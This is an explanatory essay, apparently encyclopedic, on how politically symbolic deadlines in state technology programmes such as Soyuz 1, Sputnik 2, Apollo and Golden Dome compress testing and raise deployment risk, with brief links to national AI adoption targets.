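# Politically symbolic deadlines in state technology programmes and their effect on deployment risk

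## What a symbolic deadline is and what it can do to a programme

A symbolic deadline is a date that a government chooses for a project for its political meaning, regardless of the technical state of the work. Governments have set such deadlines for spacecraft, power stations, weapons, medicines and computer systems. They now set them for artificial intelligence, mostly through adoption targets, which are goals for the share of people, firms or agencies using a technology by a given year. These deadlines can affect safety because testing takes time and tends to come last, so when a project runs late, the people in charge may shorten testing to meet the date.

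"Symbolic deadline" is not a standard term, but APM, the professional body for project managers in Britain, lists fixed deadlines that are "politically driven rather than reality based" among the problems of delivering public projects.

Symbolic deadlines are of three kinds. A commemorative deadline falls on an anniversary, a holiday or a party congress. The United States wanted three small reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by its 250th anniversary on 4 July 2026, and it met that goal, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for third US reactor ahead of 4 July deadline* (2026). A plan-cycle deadline falls at the end of a planning or budget period. Soviet factories worked to one every month, and the rush at the end of each period was called storming. A political-term deadline is tied to an election or the end of a leader's term. When President Trump chose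 a design for the Golden Dome missile defence system in May 2025, he expected it to be "fully operational before the end of my term", according to the Associated Press' *Trump selects concept for $175 billion 'Golden Dome' missile defense system*.

A fair way to tell whether a deadline is symbolic is to ask what harm a month's delay would do, and to whom. If the main harm would be embarrassment to the people who announced the date, the deadline is symbolic. Many hard deadlines have other consequences. A Mars probe that misses its launch window must wait about 26 months for Earth and Mars to be well placed again. A supplier who misses a contract date owes money, though the two sides can usually renegotiate at a price. An army facing a new enemy weapon needs a countermeasure soon because soldiers die in the meantime.

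A deadline based on a shaky estimate is not symbolic if better evidence would change it, whereas no evidence about a reactor changes the date of a national anniversary. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models how long a regulator could hold back a leading AI company without handing the lead to a rival. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan adds those 12 months to the 18 that development would take at full speed and gets a limit of 30 months. The 12-month estimate may be wrong, but better evidence about the rival would change it, and the limit would change with it.

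Many real deadlines have both practical and symbolic reasons behind them. Golden Dome responds to a military concern, and its supporters would call it urgent. But its deadline is the end of the president's term in January 2029, a date that does not correspond to any increase in the threat from foreign missiles.

### What can give way

When a programme with a fixed deadline runs late, its managers can move the deadline, reduce the scope, spend more, test less, or misreport progress.

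Postponing a deadline is often the safest choice for the people the technology will affect. England's health service planned to start rolling out care.data nationally in March 2014. The scheme would share anonymised patient records with researchers and companies. The health service delayed the start by six months because of concern that the public knew too little about the scheme, and then declined to promise a new date, saying "we do not subscribe to artificial deadlines", according to ITPro's *NHS England slams "artificial" Care.data relaunch deadlines*.

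When a leader's name is attached to a deadline, officials are likely to reduce the programme's scope to meet it. In January 2025 Trump ordered a design for a defence against all forms of missile attack "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". In September 2026 the general in charge, Michael Guetlein, described a smaller system. The first stage, due by 2028, would join up existing systems against rogue states and surprise strikes on the national leadership, and a second stage with next-generation technology would follow by 2035. Two cost figures in the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) give some idea of the difference. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that fully carried out the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while Guetlein put his own programme at $185 billion over ten.

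Building in stages can be good engineering, and Guetlein announced the stages openly. It would become a problem if officials declared Golden Dome complete in 2028. That would be a narrowed milestone, meaning that the target keeps its name but less is required to meet it. As early as May 2025, an American official told the Associated Press that some initial capability was the more likely result by the end of the term.

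A late programme can sometimes meet a fixed date by spending more. Olympic hosts cannot normally move the opening ceremony, and *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) describes the Games as the only type of project that has never come in on budget. The fixed date is only part of the reason, since hosts also promise to cover overruns and most have little experience of staging a Games. Extra spending does not always make a project faster. Frederick Brooks, who wrote in the 1970s about managing large software projects, observed that adding people to a late one makes it later.

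That leaves testing, which is exposed because it comes near the end and because nobody watching a launch can see that a test is missing. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers. Most of the high-quality studies reported that people under time pressure produced more work but of lower quality, and researchers most often detected the effect during quality assurance. The pressure usually came from bad cost estimates, not politics, so the review is evidence about time pressure in general and provides little evidence about anniversary deadlines in particular.

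Premature fielding means putting a technology into use before it has undergone the tests that its own developers or regulators had called necessary beforehand. A launch that skipped one of those tests counts as premature even if it went well.

Finally, there is false reporting, which means telling superiors or the public that a target was met when it was not. It is closely related to skipped testing, as a model by the management scholar Robert Austin shows. Two software developers each face some chance, *p*, of getting an impossible deadline. One who does can admit the delay or take a shortcut that the manager cannot detect. Admitting the delay carries a career penalty, *C*, but only if the other developer appears to be on time. A shortcut by either developer carries a smaller penalty, *Q*, because bad software reflects on everyone. An honest colleague appears to be on time only when their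 own deadline is realistic, so the average penalty for admitting a delay is then *C* × (1 − *p*). Both developers may therefore be honest once *p* reaches 1 − *Q*/*C*, but below that point both take shortcuts.

The theory implies, oddly, that impossible deadlines do less damage to honesty when everybody has them. Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, tested this on German students close to finishing their degrees, first with abstract choices for money and then with real programming tasks. For the parameter values used, the theory predicted that shortcuts would start to fall once 50 percent of deadlines were impossible. Students did take fewer shortcuts when impossible deadlines were common enough, but the share had to be higher than 50 percent. Results from students in a laboratory may not apply to a ministry. If they do, an awkward case would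 be a single prestige project with an impossible date among projects with realistic ones, because its managers would be alone in admitting delay.

A programme can lose several of these things at once. The National Programme for IT, a £12.4 billion attempt to computerise Britain's health service, began in 2002, and ministers pushed it to deliver before the next election. *eGovernment Failure and Political Timescales* (2007), by Richard Heeks of the University of Manchester, attributes a series of bad decisions to that deadline. Officials signed huge contracts in under a year, against an industry average of 27 months. They had no time to find out what hospitals needed, bought software designed around American medical billing, and ignored bad news that might have slowed the programme. It still fell behind schedule. By April 2007 it had installed 10 percent of the hospital administration systems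 it had aimed for and none of the clinical record systems. Heeks relied heavily on a magazine investigation and wrote while the programme was still running. The link to the election is his interpretation, although the speed of the contracts fits it well.

### A worked example

Deployment risk is the chance that a technology causes harm once in use, multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose a new system has a 12 percent chance of an accident if it launches today, and an accident would cost 100 units. Its deployment risk is 12 units. Each month of testing cuts the chance by a third, and each month of delay costs 1 unit. After *t* months the expected total cost is

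12 × (2/3)^*t* + *t*

The table gives that total, followed by the total as seen by a leader who gets a political reward worth 6 units for launching at one particular moment.

| Months of testing | Chance of accident | Total cost | Total less 6 for launching today | Total less 6 for launching in month three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0% | 12.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 8.0% | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 5.3% | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
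| 3 | 3.6% | 6.6 | 6.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2.4% | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 1.6% | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

With no symbolic date, the best choice is to test for four months before launching. The fourth month removes about 1.2 units of risk for 1 unit of delay, but a fifth would remove only 0.8. After four months, the chance of an accident at launch is about 2.4 percent.

With the reward for launching today included, the leader sees a loss of 6.0 units from launching and 6.4 from waiting, and so launches today, with five times the accident risk. Only the leader gets the reward, so everyone else is 5.6 units worse off than if the leader had waited.

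If the same reward is attached to month three, the leader launches one month early. The chance of an accident rises from 2.4 to 3.6 percent, and the extra harm to everyone else is about 0.2 units. The harm therefore depends much more on how far the date falls ahead of readiness than on whether a symbolic date exists. A date close to readiness easily changes the leader's decision, since any reward above 0.2 is enough, but it does little damage. A date far ahead of readiness does a lot of damage, but only if the reward is large enough to make the leader meet it.

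A smaller reward is enough to bring the launch forward to today if the leader discounts the harm or underestimates the risk. A leader who counts only half the harm from an accident, because the victims are other people, will launch today for a reward of 1.4 units. Engineers who fear for their jobs might also report a 5 percent chance of an accident when the true chance is 12 percent. A leader who believes them will launch today for a reward of 0.8 units, even when counting all the harm.

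The example also depends on testing being effective. If each month cut the chance by a tenth instead of a third, the best wait would be two months, the chance would still be 9.7 percent after that wait, and launching today would be only 0.3 units worse. This is a difficulty for AI because nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, and Gan builds his whole analysis around that gap.

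*Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) weighs the cost of testing time against the higher cost of fixing faults after release, and finds that if delay is expensive enough, the cheapest policy is not to test at all. A political reward for an early date has the same effect as making delay expensive. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) similarly finds that manufacturers who value only immediate rewards do not test in stages.

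Delay sometimes does serious harm, and then an early launch may be right. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and concludes that for people now alive even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. One can reject his estimate of the harm from waiting and still accept the form of the argument. In the example, launching at 12 percent is a mistake only because a month's delay does so little harm.

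A programme can also make a reward depend on a test. In the competition to build Golden Dome's space-based interceptors, the Space Force will pay $126 million to each team that completes the next milestone, which includes a flight test, the Arms Control Association reports. The first team to do so gets another $40 million, which restores some of the pressure to hurry.

### Where opinion divides

There are four competing views of what such dates do in practice. The first is that fixed dates send unready technology into service. Its best-known case is Soyuz 1, the Soviet flight that killed its pilot in 1967. The second is that fixed dates get hard projects finished that would otherwise drag on, as when Apollo reached the Moon by the end of the 1960s. The third is that the date is not the real cause of the failures, because weak oversight, bad design or secrecy would have led to them anyway.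 The fourth is that deadlines in planned systems mainly corrupt reporting, so the typical result is a target met only on paper rather than an accident.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a near date makes decisions worse by itself or only where something else is already wrong. People also differ over which of the five things gives way when the date cannot move, and whether independent control of safety gates (tests or reviews that a project must pass before the next step, whatever the date) removes the danger. It is uncertain how far experience with rockets and reactors applies to national AI targets, since an adoption target usually has no launch day, and any harm would probably build up through thousands of separate decisions to start using a system.

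## The view that fixed dates send unready technology into service

Historians of Soviet spaceflight have made the most detailed case for this view, drawing on diaries, memoirs and archives that have revealed since the late 1980s how the engineers made their decisions. Soviet leaders liked to mark holidays with launches. The historians argue that when a test fails, engineers must repair the fault and then test the repair. If a date is close, there may be no time for the second test, so the people in charge must decide whether to trust the repair. They tend to trust it because their superiors are waiting and they have worked on the machine for years, so a dangerous launch can go ahead without anyone ordering one.

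The main example is Soyuz 1, on which the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died in April 1967. The historian Asif Siddiqi described the flight in NASA's *Challenge to Apollo* (2000) and again in The Space Review's *Fifty years later* (2017), after a colleague had transcribed the recordings of Komarov's conversations with the ground.

### Three failed tests

Soyuz was a new crewed spacecraft, intended for trips to space stations and perhaps to the Moon. The plan for its first crewed mission was for Komarov to take off alone and for a second ship to follow a day later with three men. After the ships docked, two of the three would climb across in spacesuits and return to Earth with Komarov. Soviet engineers had never docked two spacecraft.

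Three uncrewed tests preceded the crewed mission, and all of them failed. The first ship, in November 1966, could not point itself correctly for re-entry and blew up. In December the second failed to lift off, and an explosion wrecked the launch pad. The planners then added another uncrewed flight, using a ship built for a crew, and moved the crewed mission to March 1967. The extra test caused little delay, since they had to wait for work on the other pad anyway.

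The third ship reached orbit in February 1967, but it failed to turn its solar panels towards the Sun and used up the fuel in its main steering system. It came down far off course on the frozen Aral Sea and sank through the ice. After divers recovered it, engineers found a 30 by 10 millimetre hole in the bottom, which they traced to a badly fitted plug in the heat shield. The cabin would have lost its air through the hole, and because Soyuz crews were not going to wear spacesuits during re-entry, anyone aboard would have died.

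### The decision to fly a crew

Vasily Mishin took over the design bureau responsible for Soyuz in 1966, after the death of Sergei Korolev, who had led Soviet human spaceflight from the start. In February and March 1967, Mishin's deputies considered whether to fly a fourth uncrewed test or go straight to a crewed flight.

The arguments for flying a crew were respectable. Most members of the State Commission, the body overseeing the flights, thought a cosmonaut could have corrected the steering faults by hand. The engineers had also removed the plug and now made the heat shield in one piece. Mishin asked each organisation whether its system was ready, and most recommended a crewed flight. Ivan Prudnikov, a department chief at the bureau, objected that the new heat shield had not had enough testing. Two generals, Aleksandr Mrykin and Anatoly Kirillov, objected at other stages, but all three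 men were overruled by majority vote.

Asking about each system separately did not establish whether the whole spacecraft worked. No Soyuz had yet completed a flight without serious trouble, and The Space Review calls a fully successful automated flight before a crewed one a "cardinal rule" of the early space race. By that standard, Soyuz 1 was fielded prematurely. There had been an exception to the rule in 1965, when a cosmonaut made the first spacewalk, under Korolev, without a fully successful test mission beforehand.

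As the launch approached, some of those involved kept their doubts out of the formal record. On 25 March Leonid Smirnov, who headed the defence industry commission, asked whether the equipment would work smoothly. Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of cosmonaut training, expressed full confidence and added, "We believe Mishin." On 14 April the technical heads reported at least 101 anomalies in the two ships, and the State Commission decided to begin fuelling. The next day Kamanin wrote in his diary that he was not fully confident of success but had "no sufficiently weighty grounds to object to the launch". On 20 April all the chief designers confirmed that they were ready.

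Kamanin's diary is stronger evidence for this view than an order from the Kremlin would be. He had no proof that the ship would fail, and he treated that as a reason to go ahead. A safety gate is supposed to hold the launch until someone has shown that the ship is fit to fly.

### The flight and the parachute

Komarov took off before dawn on 23 April. The ship's left solar panel did not open, so it had only about half the current it needed. A sensor that used the Sun and stars to point the ship had fogged up, and exhaust from the small thrusters interfered with a second set of sensors. The controllers cancelled the launch of the second ship and told Komarov to come home on his 17th orbit.

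The first attempt failed because the ship lost its orientation in the Earth's shadow, and the control system correctly blocked the engine from firing. The batteries would last only a couple more orbits. Komarov had to line the ship up by eye against the Earth's horizon, switch to gyroscopes while he crossed the dark side, and check the alignment when he came back into daylight. He had never trained for this. He managed it on the 19th orbit, and the engine fired for 146 seconds as planned. In his last exchanges with the ground, he said he felt excellent and thanked everyone.

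The small braking parachute opened, but it could not pull the main parachute out of its container. The reserve then came out beneath the braking parachute, tangled with it and never filled. The capsule hit the ground at about 144 kilometres per hour.

The official investigators blamed the design of the container. When its lid came off high in the atmosphere, the pressure inside dropped sharply while the cabin around it stayed at sea-level pressure. The difference squeezed the container and jammed the parachute. None of the three test flights could have revealed this. Only the third ship had descended far enough to open its parachute, and the hole in its bottom had already let the cabin pressure equalise. At least four drop tests had also failed to reveal the fault, which the investigators attributed to chance.

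A second explanation circulated among the engineers. Boris Chertok, one of Mishin's deputies, wrote that factory workers had baked the heat-resistant coating onto both ships without covers on the parachute containers, which left the inside walls rough and sticky. In 2000 Siddiqi thought this was the more likely cause. By 2017 he was more cautious and noted that some of the factory's workers angrily denied it. Mishin believed for many years that someone had packed the parachute incorrectly.

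If either the official explanation or Chertok's is right, the second ship had the same fault. If the mission had gone to plan, all four cosmonauts would probably have died, so the jammed solar panel may have saved three lives.

A fourth uncrewed flight might well have used one of these two ships, since the third test had also used a ship built for a crew. That ship would then probably have crashed with nobody aboard. The best reason for thinking that skipping the test led to Komarov's death is that a test of the whole ship can reveal faults that nobody has thought of. None of the dissenters had thought of the parachutes, and the heat shield that worried Prudnikov did not cause the accident.

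### What the documents do not support

Many people know a more dramatic version of the story, in which everyone expected Komarov to die. Much of it comes from *Starman*, a biography of Yuri Gagarin, the first man in space and Komarov's backup for the flight. In that version, Gagarin and other inspectors found 203 faults in the ship (IFLScience traces this figure to the book), but a ten-page memo listing them never reached the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Komarov refused to withdraw because Gagarin would have taken his place, and Gagarin turned up on launch day demanding a spacesuit. The story also has Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, weeping on a video call at the end, and American listening posts hearing Komarov cry with rage as he fell.

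Natalie Wolchover reported in *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors* (2011) that the new claims in the 2011 edition came from a single former KGB officer, Venyamin Russayev, whose account nobody had verified. Several details are wrong. Soyuz crews did not wear spacesuits for launch or landing until after another fatal accident in 1971, so Gagarin had no reason to ask for one. In a rebuttal in Gizmodo's *What really happened to cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov*, Siddiqi pointed out that there was no video phone in 1967 and that Kosygin never spoke to Komarov. He did not address the memo, for which Russayev's word is the main evidence. The closest documented figure to the 203 faults is the 101 anomalies that the technical heads reported to the State Commission.

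The story of Komarov's screams is doubtful on physical grounds, because the antenna he would have needed was in the lines of the main parachute, which never left its container, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight*. The capsule had another antenna in its hatch, but nobody was close enough to receive its signal. Komarov is calm throughout the recordings, apart from one remark that he might not have enough time to line up the ship.

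There is also evidence that the cosmonauts were impatient to fly. Mishin's notes from 17 January 1967 describe Komarov pressing for a quick move to crewed flights, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz-1 flight planning*. Chertok heard the same from Gagarin. Komarov said this before the third test failed, so he may have changed his mind by April. Still, the evidence weakens the view that cautious cosmonauts opposed reckless officials all along.

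### How much the date mattered

Komarov's launch in 1967 came eight days before May Day, and the 50th anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution followed in November. Time's *Death of a Cosmonaut* reported that spring that Moscow had hinted for months at space spectaculars for the November anniversary. Komarov dedicated his flight to it the day before he took off. Brezhnev was also meeting foreign communist leaders at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia the week of the launch, and a success would have given him something to boast about.

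None of this proves that anyone set the launch date to suit the calendar. Siddiqi first writes that "there is reason to believe" the flight was timed to fall near May Day, but he is firmer in his conclusion, where he lists the anniversaries among three underlying causes. RussianSpaceWeb found at least one Russian source claiming that Dmitry Ustinov, the senior party official responsible for the rocket industry, pushed Mishin to fly before the Karlovy Vary meeting. That is weak evidence for such a specific claim. The crewed mission had also been due in March, well before May Day, and its final date depended partly on the roughly eight days that the crews needed to prepare the rockets.

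The holiday may explain the lack of a fourth test better than it explains the launch date. The extra test after the December explosion had caused little delay, but another after February would have pushed the crewed flight back, quite possibly past May Day. An uncrewed flight would have been a poor showpiece for the holiday.

Mishin gave both sides some support in a 1990 interview. He complained that his engineers had never worked without pressure from above, and that ignorant officials thought they were doing their duty by shouting "Let's go, let's go!" But when the interviewer asked whether his deputies might have made mistakes in the preparations, he replied that "the deadlines and the pressure from above have nothing to do with that". He said that no supervisor would have approved the flight without being certain of his own system.

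Mishin's denial deserves some weight, because blaming the politicians would have been an easy excuse in 1990. But he was also defending his engineers and his own decision. His argument has the same weakness as his 1967 poll, because every supervisor could be certain of his own system while the ship as a whole remained unproven. If the official account of the parachute is right, the fault came from the interaction of two systems, a pressurised cabin and a container inside it.

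Siddiqi answers in *Challenge to Apollo* that the pressure did not need to be explicit. Participants denied that Brezhnev or Ustinov had pressed them to fly as soon as possible, but when either man complained about the lack of Soviet successes, the leading designers had reason to fear for their jobs. This is plausible and fits Kamanin's diary. It also makes the view harder to test, because a historian who finds no order can still say that everyone understood what the leaders wanted.

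The Soviet Union had other reasons to hurry. It had not put anyone in space for two years, while the United States had flown ten crewed Gemini missions. Siddiqi considers a culture that discouraged dissent "perhaps most important". Kamanin told Warsaw Radio in March that haste had killed the three American astronauts of Apollo 1, and that the Soviet side was not tied to any date.

Competition with the United States had not been enough by itself to make the same design bureau skip its tests before the first crewed orbital flight. In December 1960, with the Americans close behind, the bureau had two failures in a row. It had already given up its target of flying a man that month. In January 1961 the State Commission planned two more uncrewed flights, using the version of the ship that would carry a man, and made the crewed flight depend on their success. Both succeeded, and Gagarin flew in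 April. Comparing this episode with 1967 does not isolate the effect of the anniversaries, however, because by then Korolev was dead and the Soviet Union had fallen behind.

### Sputnik 2

The link between the date and the decision to launch is much clearer for Sputnik 2. The first Sputnik went up on 4 October 1957. According to Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo*, accounts differ in detail, but most agree that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then asked Korolev for another launch by 7 November, the 40th anniversary of the Revolution, and that Korolev offered to send a dog. Frol Kozlov, whom Khrushchev had put in charge of the arrangements, told Korolev that the launch must come in time for the anniversary "without fail". The official order followed on 12 October, and Korolev called his deputies back from a seaside holiday.

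The engineers had less than a month, so they simplified the design and reused the sphere from the first satellite and a dog container meant for a high-altitude rocket. They left the satellite attached to the rocket's final stage so that it could share the rocket's radio equipment and stay cooler. They had neither the time nor the technology to bring the dog back, and planned to poison her before her oxygen ran out.

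Laika went up on 3 November. The cooling system did not work properly, and she died of overheating. Siddiqi's book, published in 2000, dates her death to the fourth day of the flight. In 2002, 45 years after the launch, the Russian scientist Dimitri Malashenkov revealed at a congress in Houston that she had lived for only five to seven hours.

The anniversary clearly determined the design and probably contributed to the cooling failure. But the case is limited evidence of dangerous deployment, because the engineers had never expected Laika to survive and there is no sign that they skipped a test they had called necessary.

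Korolev and the other chief designers had informally aimed to launch the first Sputnik on 17 September 1957, the centenary of the birth of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of spaceflight theory. When that became unrealistic, they dropped the target, and Korolev spent the day at a celebration in Moscow. The engineers had set the date themselves, so no leader was waiting for them to meet it.

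### The R-16 explosion

On 24 October 1960 a new long-range missile, the R-16, exploded on its launch pad at Baikonur while crews were still working on it. Siddiqi reports estimates of between 92 and 165 deaths. The dead included Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, who had been sitting near the rocket. The government told the public that he had died in a plane crash.

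The crews had fuelled the missile the day before and then found faults in it. Nedelin and the other managers decided to make repairs with the fuel aboard and about 200 people nearby, rather than take the safe course of draining the tanks and starting again. During the final preparations an electrical command started the second-stage engine, which burned through the first-stage tanks below it. The official inquiry criticised the managers for overconfidence and hasty decisions.

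According to many accounts, Khrushchev wanted a successful launch before 7 November, the anniversary of the October Revolution. That is plausible, but two other pressures could explain the haste. The Soviet Union had very few missiles that could reach the United States, and its military wanted the R-16 urgently. The R-16's fuel was also corrosive, so a fuelled missile could stand for only a short time before it needed a major overhaul, and that deadline was much closer than the anniversary. The R-16 disaster is therefore strong evidence that haste can kill people, but weaker evidence that the anniversary caused the haste.

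### The Tu-144

The Tu-144, the Soviet rival to the British and French supersonic airliner Concorde, first flew on the last day of 1968. It began carrying mail on 26 December 1975, a few days before the end of a five-year plan. It received its certificate of airworthiness on 29 October 1977 and carried its first paying passengers, from Moscow to Alma-Ata, on 1 November, six days before the 60th anniversary of the October Revolution.

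The aircraft was not ready for regular service. One widely repeated tally gives 226 faults in 181 hours of cargo and passenger flying. Aeroflot, the state airline, ran only 55 passenger flights before stopping them in June 1978, soon after a newer version crashed on a test flight, killing two of its crew.

The main reason to suspect a symbolic deadline is the timing of the Tu-144's launch, but the Soviet Union had so many holidays and plan targets that some launches would fall near one by chance. It is also unclear whether the Tu-144 entered service prematurely in the strict sense, because it passed formal certification. If officials lowered the standard so that it would pass, the certification process itself failed. No passenger died in the aircraft's scheduled service, although a Tu-144 had crashed at the Paris air show in 1973, killing its crew of six and eight people on the ground.

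### North Korea's destroyers

On 21 May 2025 North Korea tried to launch a 5,000-tonne destroyer sideways at Chongjin while its leader, Kim Jong Un, watched. The stern slid into the water first, the bow stuck on the slipway and the ship ended up on its side. Kim called the accident a criminal act caused by carelessness, and the authorities detained several officials, including the shipyard's chief engineer.

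There is no strong evidence that a symbolic date caused the accident. The country had launched its first destroyer of this type less than a month earlier, on the anniversary of a revolutionary army, but 21 May, the date of the accident, was not a comparable holiday. The shipyard also had little experience with large warships, which could explain the failure even if there was no deadline.

The repair, on the other hand, had an explicitly political deadline. Kim ordered the yard to restore the ship before a meeting of the ruling party's central committee in late June, calling this a political matter affecting the authority of the state. The yard had the ship upright within about two weeks, and Kim attended a second launch on 12 June. State media presented this as a full recovery, but a ship that floats can still have damaged machinery, and outsiders had no way to inspect this one.

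In July 2025 state media announced that workers at another shipyard, in Nampo, would build a third destroyer by 10 October 2026, the anniversary of the party's founding. Launching the ship on that date would be weak evidence that it was ready for service, since a warship normally undergoes much of its fitting out and all of its sea trials after launch.

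## The view that fixed dates get hard projects finished

Many people who have run large programmes think a public date does more good than harm. They argue that without one, engineers keep improving the design, money goes to other projects, and nobody can say whether the work is late. They add that a date lets a manager end an argument by asking which option will be ready in time. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), a report on a fire that had killed three astronauts a year earlier, still defends the date of the American Moon landing. It calls the date essential to efficient management and warns that without a schedule the programme would need "more and more time and more and more money".

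Experiments on procrastination give this argument mixed support. In a 2002 study by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, students paid to proofread three texts found more errors and were late less often if they had weekly deadlines than if they had a single deadline at the end. But in a field experiment that Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman published in 2020, deadlines that students set for themselves did not raise the share of tasks they finished. Stephen Knowles and colleagues asked people to fill in an online survey for charity, and got fewer replies when they allowed a month than when they allowed a week or set no deadline. They suggested that people treat a distant deadline as permission to put a job off.

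The experiments used small tasks for individuals and did not measure coordination between teams. In a national programme, thousands of teams depend on one another, so a common date may help them coordinate even if nobody is procrastinating. The usual evidence for this is Apollo, which landed people on the Moon in July 1969, five months before the deadline President Kennedy had set in 1961.

### How Kennedy chose the date

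In December 1959 NASA expected to send people to the Moon after 1970. By February 1961 a working group under George Low, a senior planner at the agency, had concluded that a landing would need no new invention and could happen between 1968 and 1971. In *Project Apollo*, the space historian John Logsdon describes how politics then superseded these plans. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth that April, and Kennedy asked his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, to find a dramatic space project that the United States could win. Wernher von Braun, who led NASA's rocket builders, recommended a Moon landing. A landing would take a rocket ten times as powerful as any the Soviet Union had, so the Soviet lead in rockets would matter little.

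NASA told Johnson that it might attempt a landing as early as 1967, the 50th anniversary of the Russian Revolution. American leaders believed that the Soviet Union was planning a spectacular flight to mark the anniversary. *The NASA Position* suggests that this may be why 1967 came up, but the evidence is thin because it relies on a 1994 interview with Robert Seamans, who had been NASA's general manager. A simpler explanation is that NASA's earlier studies already allowed it to call a landing by 1967 feasible, given approval and enough money, as Logsdon points out in *Planning for a Lunar Journey*.

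James Webb, the head of NASA, knew that space projects often ran late, so he suggested promising a Moon landing by the end of the decade, which gave the engineers two more years to solve any problems. The White House agreed, and on 25 May 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a landing "before this decade is out".

Kennedy's deadline of landing on the Moon by the end of the 1960s was symbolic, since a landing in January 1970 would have embarrassed the government without harming anyone. But he set it after his officials had asked engineers how long the work would take and added a margin.

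### Money, priority and design

Kennedy asked for the money in the same speech. He told Congress that it would be better not to go at all than to go only half way, according to NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*. NASA's budget rose by 89 percent in the first year and by 101 percent in the second. Its contractors' workforce grew from 57,000 in 1961 to 376,700 at the end of 1965. When Webb told Kennedy in November 1962 that Apollo was only one of NASA's top priorities, Kennedy corrected him and said that some of the other programmes could slip by six or nine months without strategic consequences.

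The date also helped to settle the biggest argument about the design, which was how to reach the Moon. Six months after the speech, NASA had still not decided, and Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, complained that none of the crucial hardware had got beyond the study phase. NASA could build a giant rocket to fly straight to the surface, join parts of a ship together in Earth orbit, or leave the main ship in orbit around the Moon and send down a small lander that would fly back up to meet it. The third option needed much less weight, so a single Saturn V rocket could launch the whole mission.

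Von Braun's centre favoured joining the parts in Earth orbit until June 1962, when von Braun astonished his staff by choosing the small lander. He said it offered the best chance of success within the decade. Wiesner objected to the choice until November, partly because it left little spare weight if the ship needed more shielding. Webb told Kennedy that nobody could prove the choice right in advance, but that NASA had to decide then to stay on schedule.

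It is less clear that the date protected the budget. Vannevar Bush, who had led American science during the Second World War, urged Webb in April 1963 to have all dates removed from the plans until preliminary experiments had clarified the situation. That autumn the government considered slowing Apollo down or cancelling it. Its review, finished a week after Kennedy's assassination, recommended continuing as planned, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *John F. Kennedy's Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today*. By then Apollo had become partly a memorial to Kennedy, which may have protected it better than the date did.

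A deadline is also supposed to expose delay, as this one did in September 1963, when two NASA engineers, John Disher and Del Tischler, reviewed the programme for its new manager, George Mueller. They found that a landing within the decade was unlikely at an acceptable risk, and that the first attempt would probably come in late 1971. Seamans called their briefing unsatisfactory, and by some accounts he asked for the material to be destroyed. Mueller responded to the warning by changing how NASA would test the rocket.

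### Testing the whole rocket at once

Von Braun's engineers were used to testing rockets in steps. They would fly a working first stage with water in place of the upper stages, and add a working second stage only after the first had flown successfully. In *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, von Braun recalled that with this approach the Saturn V would have needed at least ten flights without a crew before anyone dared to put astronauts on it. The Moon landing might have come on the 17th flight.

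In *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, Mueller (1963) ordered a different approach called all-up testing, in which the first Saturn V would fly with all three stages working and an Apollo spacecraft on top. The Air Force had already tested its Minuteman missile this way, and Mueller had worked on that programme.

He had an engineering argument as well as a deadline. The upper stages burned liquid hydrogen, which is so light that it needs much larger tanks than the same weight of water. A test rocket carrying water would be much shorter than the real one, so air would flow around it differently and it would vibrate differently, and the engineers would learn less from flying it. They could fill full-sized tanks with hydrogen, but then they might as well burn it. The risk was that an early failure in the first stage would destroy the whole rocket before they learned anything about the other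 two stages.

All-up testing relied on extensive work on the ground. Engineers fired the first stage at full thrust on a test stand and built a simulator on which all the rocket's major systems could run together. They tested parts under conditions somewhat worse than they expected in flight. The third stage also flew on a smaller rocket, the Saturn IB.

The first Saturn V flew on 9 November 1967 and met all its objectives. The second flew in April 1968. Each of its three stages had a separate failure, and the rocket shook lengthwise in a way that could have injured a crew. According to NASA, von Braun admitted, "With three engines out, we just cannot go to the Moon."

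Von Braun concluded that the landing could not have happened as early as 1969 without all-up testing. The gamble was fairly safe, because a failure would have destroyed a rocket but killed no one. Mueller also made the decision six years before the deadline, which left time to return to testing in steps, and von Braun had insisted on keeping fallback plans.

### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown inside the first Apollo spacecraft meant to carry a crew. The spacecraft stood on an unfuelled rocket and was due to fly in February. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure. A fire started, probably from an electrical arc, and spread through the cabin in seconds. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove and opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. All three men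 died from breathing toxic gases.

The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* does not list the schedule as a cause in any of its eleven findings. The board called the test conditions "extremely hazardous", but nobody had classified the test as dangerous, so no fire or medical teams were standing by. Compton (1989) reports in *Where No Man Has Gone Before* that the cabin contained some 70 pounds (32 kilograms) of flammable netting, foam and Velcro.

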